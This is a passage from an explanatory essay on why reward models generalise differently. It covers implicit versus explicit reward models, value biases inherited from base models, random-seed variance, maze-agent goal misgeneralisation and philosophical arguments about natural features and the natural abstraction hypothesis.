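The advantage of implicit models on new subjects is harder to explain. After training on mathematics, they beat the explicit models on code by 74.0% to 60.4%, but both kinds were slightly below chance on every version of UltraFeedback. The learning-dynamics argument explains why explicit models would lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not why implicit models would win, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. The overall pattern held when they varied the learning rate and β for the largest language model.

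### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write one

An earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that their task is harder. An explicit model only has to recognise good answers, but raising an implicit model's score for an answer also makes that answer more likely, so an implicit model seems to need to learn to write good answers too. Writing a correct proof or program is often harder than checking one.

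Razin and colleagues reject this explanation because an implicit score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow by a large factor and still be tiny. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of writing a correct answer rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a language model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct answer could score all correct answers above all incorrect ones while that chance stayed below three in a million.

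The researchers used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether training finds such solutions. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that follows the available links, visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large network. The researchers generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, and mostly reported results for networks of ten points. Each comparison paired a valid cycle with an invalid ordering of the same points. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model.

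The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%. When asked to write a cycle for each network, the implicit models produced no correct ones, even for the training networks. Difficulty writing good answers therefore cannot be a general explanation for why implicit models rank answers poorly. It could still make DPO policies worse than policies trained with a separate reward model, because a policy has to write answers.

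### Which part of the design matters

The two designs differ in other ways that might have explained the results. An implicit score uses the hidden representations at every point in the answer, while an explicit score normally uses only the final one. An implicit score also subtracts the log-probability under the frozen copy. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations in an answer, and an implicit model without the frozen copy. Each behaved like the standard version of its kind.

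The reliance on wording seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities in general. A third design shows the language model a prompt and an answer, asks "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. This is also a token probability, but always of the same token, and the model computes it after reading the whole answer. This design behaved much like an explicit model. It was perfect on the paraphrased agreement test, scored 66.7% on the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers and, after training on RewardMATH, scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

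Released models show a similar gap. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and tested whether reward models prefer the answer in that style. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for a DPO policy from the same family used as an implicit reward model. This result does not isolate the effect of wording, because the developers did not train the two models under matched conditions and Zhou and Li paraphrased the prompts instead of the answers.

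The training target can also change what an implicit score depends on. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge mathematical reasoning in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. Standard implicit training constrains only the total score of a finished solution, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well, including some that give credit to formatting. With four base models, DPO-trained implicit models were almost as good as an explicit one at picking the best of several solutions in the training format (25.2% against 25.6% correct on average). They did worse than the explicit model when the format changed and the task was to locate mistakes in individual steps, with an average F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 32 against 37.

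Gao and colleagues then kept the log-ratio but trained the model so that the log-ratio's average up to each point in a solution predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The F1 score rose to 39, slightly above the explicit model's. They conclude that the log-ratio is not inherently unsuitable as a reward. The task and labels differ from those in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so the result does not show that the same change would fix failures on paraphrased answers.

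Wording and meaning can fit the training comparisons equally well, as size and colour did in the box example. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models, changing only how the network computes its score, and this shifted how much the models relied on each feature. That shift cannot be predicted from the data, the loss or the base model alone.

An explicit model generalises along whichever differences are prominent in its hidden representations, and these could be differences in tone or length rather than meaning. After training on general conversation, the explicit models were close to chance on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Their success with the agreement paraphrases depended on representations that existed before any reward training. Razin and colleagues found the direction in the original language models' representations that best separated the agreeing and disagreeing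 training answers. That direction already ranked every paraphrased pair correctly in the two models with instruction training, and it ranked about 97% correctly in the two without it.

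## What the base model and the random seed contribute

Explicit reward models could recognise agreement in new words because their base models already represented it. Developers who train on the same comparisons may therefore get different reward models if they start from different base models. The random seed may also make their reward models differ. It is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights of the new last layer and the order of the examples.

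### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It uses exhaustive token search, a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researcher picks a question that invites a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model, since the vocabularies include word fragments, computer code and emoji. Ranking every token can reveal preferences that nobody thought to test for.

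The 2025 search included two small reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based model.

The 2026 study tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Christian and colleagues compared how the models ranked words that psychologists have classified as expressing agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models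 ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that favoured the word "love" regardless of the question would rank it highly in both cases, so the reversal suggests that the models differ in what they treat as good. The families also differed on words for authority, loyalty and sanctity, but those differences were the same for best and worst, so they may reflect only a preference for certain words.

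The agency and communion differences between the two families had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings were normally distributed, a value of 0.4 would mean that a random ranking from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. Llama-based models favour agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

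The audit can't separate the effect of the base model from the effects of other differences among the ten reward models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. In the 2025 data, the base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. It explained little additional variation once Christian and colleagues included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard. But large Gemma-based models held the top three positions, so that analysis couldn't separate the effects of base model and leaderboard position well either.

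### Tracing the difference to the base models

A preference that comes from the base models should be visible in them before any reward training. To check this, Christian and colleagues calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns when asked for the best thing and the worst thing. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher for the best thing, Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this pattern.

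The researchers then compared the two models across the tokens that their vocabularies share. The logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities is an implicit reward, but it gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose Gemma gives a word a 10% chance and Llama gives it 60%. The log-ratio is 1.79 and the MWLR is 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63. For a junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a hundred million, the log-ratio is much larger, at 9.2, but the MWLR is almost zero.

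As a check that the measure could detect a known change in values, a copy of Gemma was trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". Those words then had the ten highest MWLR scores. In the comparison between the ordinary Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

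Most of the ten reward models in the 2025 data gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, which is a further sign of the base model's influence. Positive words are also more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone. The effect remained statistically clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This fits the idea that features common in pretraining text are more salient to a reward model, though a word's frequency is only a rough guide to the frequency of a feature such as helpfulness.

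### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. One pair learned from Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. The two models differed most in how they ranked agency and communion words at the start of training, and the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and lowered them for words such as "accuracy". The rankings then stabilised, but a gap remained.

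Other pairs were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow at all during training on Skywork, and it remained after training on the largest dataset.

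Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from the developer of the "love" and "freedom" pair still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developer's training method includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this may also have preserved the base model's values.

The gap may persist because few of the comparisons are relevant to it. People who choose between two answers to a programming question reveal nothing about whether they value freedom over love. Once a network ranks such pairs correctly, further training on them does little to change the ordering it started with. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it would account for the early narrowing and the long plateau.

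Christian and colleagues point out that one-word answers limit the questions they can ask, and that they studied only a few dimensions of value. A threshold of 100,000 comparisons for one dimension may be too low for many dimensions at once. An earlier search for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns, which suggests that the results are not limited to single words. The matched runs used fixed seeds, so they do not show how much the gap would vary with the seed. A difference between two reward models also does not show which is closer to what people value.

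Studies of language models that write answers, rather than score them, also find that the base model matters a great deal. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the seed added a smaller amount of variation. The two pretrained models also differ in size and design, so the pretraining text may not be the only cause. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models' values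 shifted a lot early in the training that follows pretraining. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

### When training pulls a strong model towards its source data

The base model's features can also be worth keeping. Le, Cao and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the comparisons that a larger one learns from, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used three collections of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one collection at a time and testing on the others of the same kind.

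In the case shown in the table, a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama learned from the original labels of HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. It then labelled other HelpSteer3 pairs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
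| Large model, teacher's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The large model did slightly better than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was close to chance on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues suggest that training may have moved its representations towards features of the source data and away from more general ones in the pretrained model. Their remedy, anchoring, adds a penalty for this movement:

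loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the current and original representations of the answers).

The original representations come from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by almost 7 points. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to each model's representations, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The anchored model's probe was 4.9 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful, so that model's representations contained more accessible information about people's preferences there.

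The average effect was much smaller than in this example. Across all combinations of training and test collections, the large model without anchoring was 6.4 points less accurate than one trained on the test collection's own labels. Anchoring reduced this shortfall to 5.5 points. A large model trained on the original source labels still fell 5.2 points short, so the change of dataset caused most of the shortfall, not the weak labels. Anchoring also failed in some cases, such as when an anchored Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%.

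Le and colleagues do not claim that drifting representations are the only cause. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and different people labelled the two collections under different instructions. A reward model could learn exactly what the HelpSteer3 labellers wanted and still disagree with the Anthropic Helpful labellers. The strongest penalty kept the representations closest to those of the pretrained model, but a weaker one gave better accuracy, so some drift was useful.

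Anchoring could also have a drawback that these accuracies do not measure. A penalty that keeps a reward model close to its base model applies both to general knowledge about good answers and to a preference for "freedom" over "love", so it could preserve both. The large gap after 630,000 comparisons appeared in models trained with a related constraint.

### How a random start can survive training

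The box example from the first section, in which the larger box is always red, shows how the base model and the seed can both permanently affect the reward model. Suppose we train only the last layer, so each training step moves its weights along the difference between the two boxes' representations.

If the base model represents colour twice as strongly as size, that difference is 1 for size and 2 for colour. Each training step changes the colour weight twice as much as the size weight, and the colour weight also multiplies a number twice as large. Colour therefore gains four points for every point size gains. The table shows what happens when the colour weight starts at zero, the size weight starts at one of three values, and training stops when the large red box leads by 3 points.

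| Starting weight for size | Final points from size | Final points from colour | Chance of choosing a large blue box over a small red one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.36 | 2.64 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 2.16 | 21% |

All three networks fit the training data equally well. Training on more comparisons of the same kind can't remove the difference between them, because every step moves the weights in the same direction and leaves their starting components in other directions unchanged. Here the base model makes colour the dominant feature, and the seed affects only how dominant it is. If the base model represented both features equally strongly, the starting weights alone would decide which box the network prefers.

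Real reward models have thousands of features, and developers usually train the base model's weights too, so the example shows how the effect can arise, not how large it is. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) comes close to this setting, with ten last layers trained on the same data on top of one frozen copy of Gemma 2B. The ten layers gave substantially different rewards to the same responses, and adding a constant to each layer's scores would not remove the differences.

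### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how the random seed affects complete reward models. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five versions at each size differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. They then turned each version into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

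The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to those they were trained on. For the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful conversation (standard deviation 0.6 points). But the models often disagreed about which of 16 answers to the same prompt was best. The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

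| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining run | Summaries, different runs | Conversation, same pretraining run | Conversation, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Using a new seed for reward training changed the reward model's choice in a third to a half of cases, and using a new seed for pretraining changed it in more than half. The reward models from different pretraining runs were trained on the same comparisons, so the extra disagreement must come from differences in the pretrained networks, even though the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed.

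Two reward models may disagree about the best answer only because several are about equally good, so comparing their scores is a better way to judge how much the disagreement matters. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the picks 1.96 higher, and those from other runs scored them 1.68 higher. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement was therefore common to all the pretraining runs, and the rest was specific to one run or one reward model. Training a policy on the scores made the disagreements larger, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

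Larger models might be less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues show little sign of this trend in reward models. From 220 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement between reward models from different pretraining runs hardly changed, and agreement between those from the same run fell. Language models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still score unusual answers differently once they are trained as reward models. Both studies also used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

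### Colour against shape in maze agents

Rare outcomes show up only when someone repeats the same training hundreds of times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this with small maze-navigating agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agents are policies that learn directly from a reward for reaching the goal, so the results are not about reward models.

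In an earlier experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, which suggested they relied more on colour than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed, and most also preferred the gem. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents went to the line while others still went to the gem. The same training procedure had apparently produced a preference for shape in some runs and for colour in others.

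This happens because the agents receive images as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that uses the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that uses the green grid can detect both and tends to choose the line. An agent's apparent preference for colour or shape therefore depends largely on which grid it uses, and the reward doesn't favour either grid.

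Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by replacing the textured backgrounds with black ones and training 100 new agents. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Some agents don't fit the explanation, including one that preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as if it relied on shape first and on the green grid second.

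They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a researcher who trains 100 has an 82% chance of seeing none. Developers of large reward models usually train far fewer than 100 copies, so they would be unlikely to find out whether theirs was an exception.

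### How much of the choice is predictable

Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models shared several errors regardless of the random seed. Policies trained to write good summaries roughly doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Some of these errors exaggerate a pattern in the preference data, where preferred summaries were already slightly longer. Others are harder to predict. Only about 8% of answers in the conversation data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so comparing the two would not have predicted an increase. Yet the share rose to about half for policies trained on three of the five reward models. Lists may have helped these policies score well on some other feature, such as thoroughness.

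Averaging reward models removes some of the errors that depend on the seed, but not the errors that all the models share. With the largest models, the best of 64 summaries according to a single reward model beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an average of five reward models from one pretraining run and 90.0% for an average of five from different runs. Policies trained on such averages still produced the lists and the overlong summaries.

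Training history can be informative too, at least for policies. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them again with a second object as the goal. Each of the 108 agents in the main analysis had a different history. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

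The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Agents tended to rely on shape more than colour, the opposite of the apparent preference in the earlier mazes, so neither feature is preferred in general. Values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. For example, if the two goals had the same colour, the agent learned to value that colour more and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of two goals with a common feature could change the final preferences considerably. Christian and colleagues found similar persistence in reward models, where the first stage is pretraining and the second is training on comparisons.

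Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It replaces the network with a small set of numbers that determine the agent's preferences, and simulates how training would change them, much as in the box example. After being fitted to some agents, it accurately predicted the choices of others, including agents with kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. The experiment had only one agent for each history, so it does not show how many of the remaining errors were due to the seed. The predictions also require knowing which features the network treats as similar, which Brown and Young had to estimate from the behaviour of agents they had already trained.

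## The argument that learners settle on natural features

Brown and Young could predict their maze agents' choices only by estimating which features the network treated as similar. Human predictions also depend on similarity, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1954 with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines something as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Suppose t is the end of 2030. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed in 2031 will be blue. Everyone expects them to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

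Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start from, so the date in grue's definition is not a reason to reject grue in favor of green. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. If we start from grue and bleen, green means grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise, as Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

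Two small networks can show the same symmetry. We describe each stone by two numbers: c is +1 for green and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for stones that someone first observes before t and −1 for the rest. The grue stones are those with g = +1, where

g = c·s.

One reward model computes a weighted sum of c and s, and another computes a weighted sum of g and s. Both train on comparisons from before t, in which people always prefer the green stone. On those pairs c and g are equal, so the two models reach the same loss. After t, the first still scores green stones higher, while the second scores blue ones higher. Neither could have learned the other's rule, because g is the product of c and s, c is the product of g and s, and a weighted sum can't reproduce the product of its inputs. The rule each model applies to new stones therefore depends on how its inputs describe them.

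Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long relied on it in predictions and explanations. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that this was not a historical accident, because evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, and green things were worth recognising. Pretraining plays a comparable role for a reward model, since it determines which inputs the model treats as similar before it is trained on any comparisons. But evolution and pretraining both happened before t, so their record fits grue as well as green. Buckner describes Quine's justification as pragmatic, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow the innate sense of similarity.

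David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others and would be so even if no minds had ever existed. In Lewis's account, physics should identify the perfectly natural properties, and any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of those. Being electrically charged is therefore more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Ted Sider objected that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions, which would make them equally natural. Other philosophers think such rankings only project human concerns onto the world.

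Even if Lewis is right, this kind of naturalness doesn't explain why a learner would find a property, and it can be a poor guide to what people want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino. But someone training a robot barista needs it to recognise a cappuccino. Being a helpful answer is probably also one of the less natural properties.

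### Useful features that people cannot see

People who call a feature natural may mean that it is easy to grasp, that it is useful to science, or that different learners keep finding it. Green is natural in all three senses, so the differences between them are easy to miss. Research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool a network, revealed these differences. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

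Slight alterations to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Alterations designed for one network also fool others, which often give the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if, as researchers first suspected, the networks had memorised random noise in their training images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found an explanation in experiments on image classifiers, not reward models. They altered images slightly until an existing network misclassified them, for example by calling a dog a cat, then gave each image that wrong label. To a person, the images just looked mislabelled. But a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to identify them.

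In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues stripped the training images of "non-robust" features, the ones that a tiny alteration can reverse. Networks trained on the new images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. According to Buckner, even research groups that doubted these results replicated and extended them. The non-robust features are useful for prediction, and different networks find them, but people can't see them.

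People may be able to see some of what the networks detect. Buckner also describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless images that networks had confidently labelled. When asked to guess the network's label from several options, people did better than chance on most of the images.

Buckner asks whether science should use features that people cannot understand. When DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered a competition to predict how proteins fold, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner suggests that such systems may rely on patterns spread across the whole protein, much as image networks rely on patterns spread across a picture. Rejecting every feature that people can't perceive would be a mistake. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people can't. Those contrasts may explain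 why a mating display works.

A feature that predicts well may still be an artefact, produced by the interaction between the data and the method of processing them, rather than a property of the thing under study. A lens flare in a photograph shows something about where the light was, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever cycling through a particular German forest on a sunny day. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

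Buckner proposes detecting artefacts by triangulation, which means training several different kinds of learner and checking whether the same feature appears in all of them. Agreement between similar learners is weaker evidence because they can share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did in several cases even with different random seeds. Buckner also proposes changing a feature to see whether the outcome changes. Padding an answer, for instance, does not make it better. A feature can therefore help predict which answers people prefer but be useless as a target for a policy.

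### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that the three meanings of "natural" mostly pick out the same features. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set it out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021). It combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
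- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth gives the example of balls bouncing around in a closed box without losing energy. Tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody could say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so these three quantities are all that anyone can use to predict the box's later effects. In general, if X is the detailed state of one system, Y the state of another system far away and S the summary, then

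P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) · P(Y | S).

Once we know S, further details of X tell us nothing about Y.

Noise has a similar effect to chaos. Suppose a yes-or-no signal passes through a chain of steps, each of which reverses it 1% of the time. Its correlation with the original is 0.98ⁿ after n steps, which is 0.82 after 10 steps, 0.13 after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. Over a long enough chain, information can survive only if every step preserves it perfectly.

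The hypothesis offers an answer to Goodman. Knowing that an emerald is green is enough to predict how it will look in a photograph. Someone who knew only that it was grue would also need to know when people first observed it. Green is therefore a better summary of the information about the emerald that is relevant elsewhere.

Wentworth's hypothesis is about how learners represent the world. Extending it to reward models takes an argument with four premises:

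1. The world has features that summarise what matters at a distance.
2. Capable learners come to represent these features.
3. A reward model can learn to use a feature from few labels if its base model already represents it.
4. The intended feature is one of them.

The conclusion is that a reward model built on a capable base model will tend to rely on the intended feature.

Even if all four premises are true, this argument has a gap, because the spurious feature may be natural as well. The argument gives us reason to expect that a network won't learn to prefer boxes that are large before 2031 and small afterwards, but no reason to expect it to learn size rather than colour, since both are ordinary features that any capable learner would represent. The spurious features in earlier sections, such as length, confidence and joint speed, are also much more like green than like grue.

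### Does the world supply a single set of features?

The success of science supports the first premise. Wentworth points out that billions of things could affect the speed of a sled, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen can get the same speed every time. In slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. Wentworth also tested the idea in a follow-up study of randomly generated networks of linked variables, comparing two distant regions of 110 variables each, and found that the information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This result supports abstractability but not human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

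A commenter on Wentworth's post describes the social sciences as an exception to the pattern of short summaries. This matters here because human values are more like the subjects of social science than like sleds.

Some of the main mathematical results describe the limit of infinite distance, but most useful features matter only over a limited range. A gear's speed of rotation, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. A theory for reward models would still have to explain which features matter at the distances people care about.

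Another difficulty is that the summaries depend on how we divide the system into variables. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near +1 or both near −1. If we describe them by their two positions, the variables share information, because each position tells us roughly where the other particle is. If we instead use their average position and the gap between them, the variables share no information, provided the random errors in the two positions are independent and equally large normal variables. This is Goodman's problem again, since the result depends on the terms of the description.

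One reply is that physical influences are local, which is a strong reason to describe the world place by place. But physicists regularly use both descriptions, and it is unclear which one we should prefer in a general theory.

### Do different learners find the same features?

*Abstractions are not Natural* explains that the convergence hypothesis covers systems with similar data and constraints, so two systems in different environments can have different concepts without refuting it. A learner's values also affect which concepts it has. Wentworth accepts that an alien who doesn't care about anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree.

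According to Wentworth, data and values determine which concepts a learner picks, but the set to pick from is roughly discrete. A learner may or may not have the concept of a tree, but it won't have a slightly different version of that concept. Similarly, different methods of sorting a scatter of points may find six clusters, or three, or two, but not a continuous range of groupings in between.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubt that the set is so limited. One cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a journey by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Western anthropologists sailed the same seas but had great difficulty understanding this method, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators had as much difficulty with maps drawn from above. Another commenter accepts that the world allows useful summaries, but not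 the stronger claim that it allows only one set of them.

Evidence from neural networks is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal features, and some adversarial examples fool several networks at once, which is also a sign of convergence. But copies of the language model BERT generalised differently when their training runs differed only in random choices. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models differing only in their pretraining seed often gave different answers the highest score.

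Even if all base models had the same discrete set of features, a reward model's score could still mix two natural features, as in the box example. The last layer computes a weighted sum whose weights can take any value, so the possible mixtures form a continuous range.

### From having a feature to learning it cheaply

Wentworth observes that people can work out what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if every grouping of atoms were a candidate meaning. A learner with a limited set of candidates needs far fewer examples. If there are a million possible features and each comparison rules out half of those that remain, 20 comparisons are enough to identify one, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

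This argument assumes that the features predict different answers to the comparisons, but size and colour always predict the same answer when every large box is red. The premise that learners settle on natural features therefore explains how a few well-chosen labels could be enough, but not why the labels developers happen to collect would be.

The premise also assumes that having information means being able to use it. Wentworth's theory measures how much information a summary contains, but not how much computation is needed to extract it. An encrypted message may contain everything in the original, but someone without the key might need longer than the age of the universe to read it. Similarly, a base model's activations could contain all the information about whether a proof is correct, but in a form that a new last layer can't use.

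Results from earlier sections fit this distinction. Tien and colleagues' scratching robot improved sharply only when its reward model received a direct indicator of a scratch, and Razin and colleagues' explicit models handled new wording because their base models already separated agreement from disagreement. The third premise is more plausible if "represents" means that the feature can be read from a weighted sum of the activations.

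### Are human values natural features?

The case for the fourth premise is strongest for models trained on human text. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that a model can't predict what people write on the internet without concepts such as betrayal, fairness and kindness, because so much human behaviour depends on them. For such a model, these concepts are as natural as the concept of a tree. A rival concept such as "pretend to be honourable while amassing power" appears much less often, so according to the post there is no reason to expect a learner to select it over ordinary honour.

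This argument doesn't require values to be natural in Lewis's sense. Wentworth agrees with a commenter that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, since anyone predicting those agents then needs it too. But the argument from frequency also implies that learners can settle on the wrong feature. Text that sounds helpful is very common, and Clymer and colleagues suspected that their reward models had learned to favour it over text that follows instructions.

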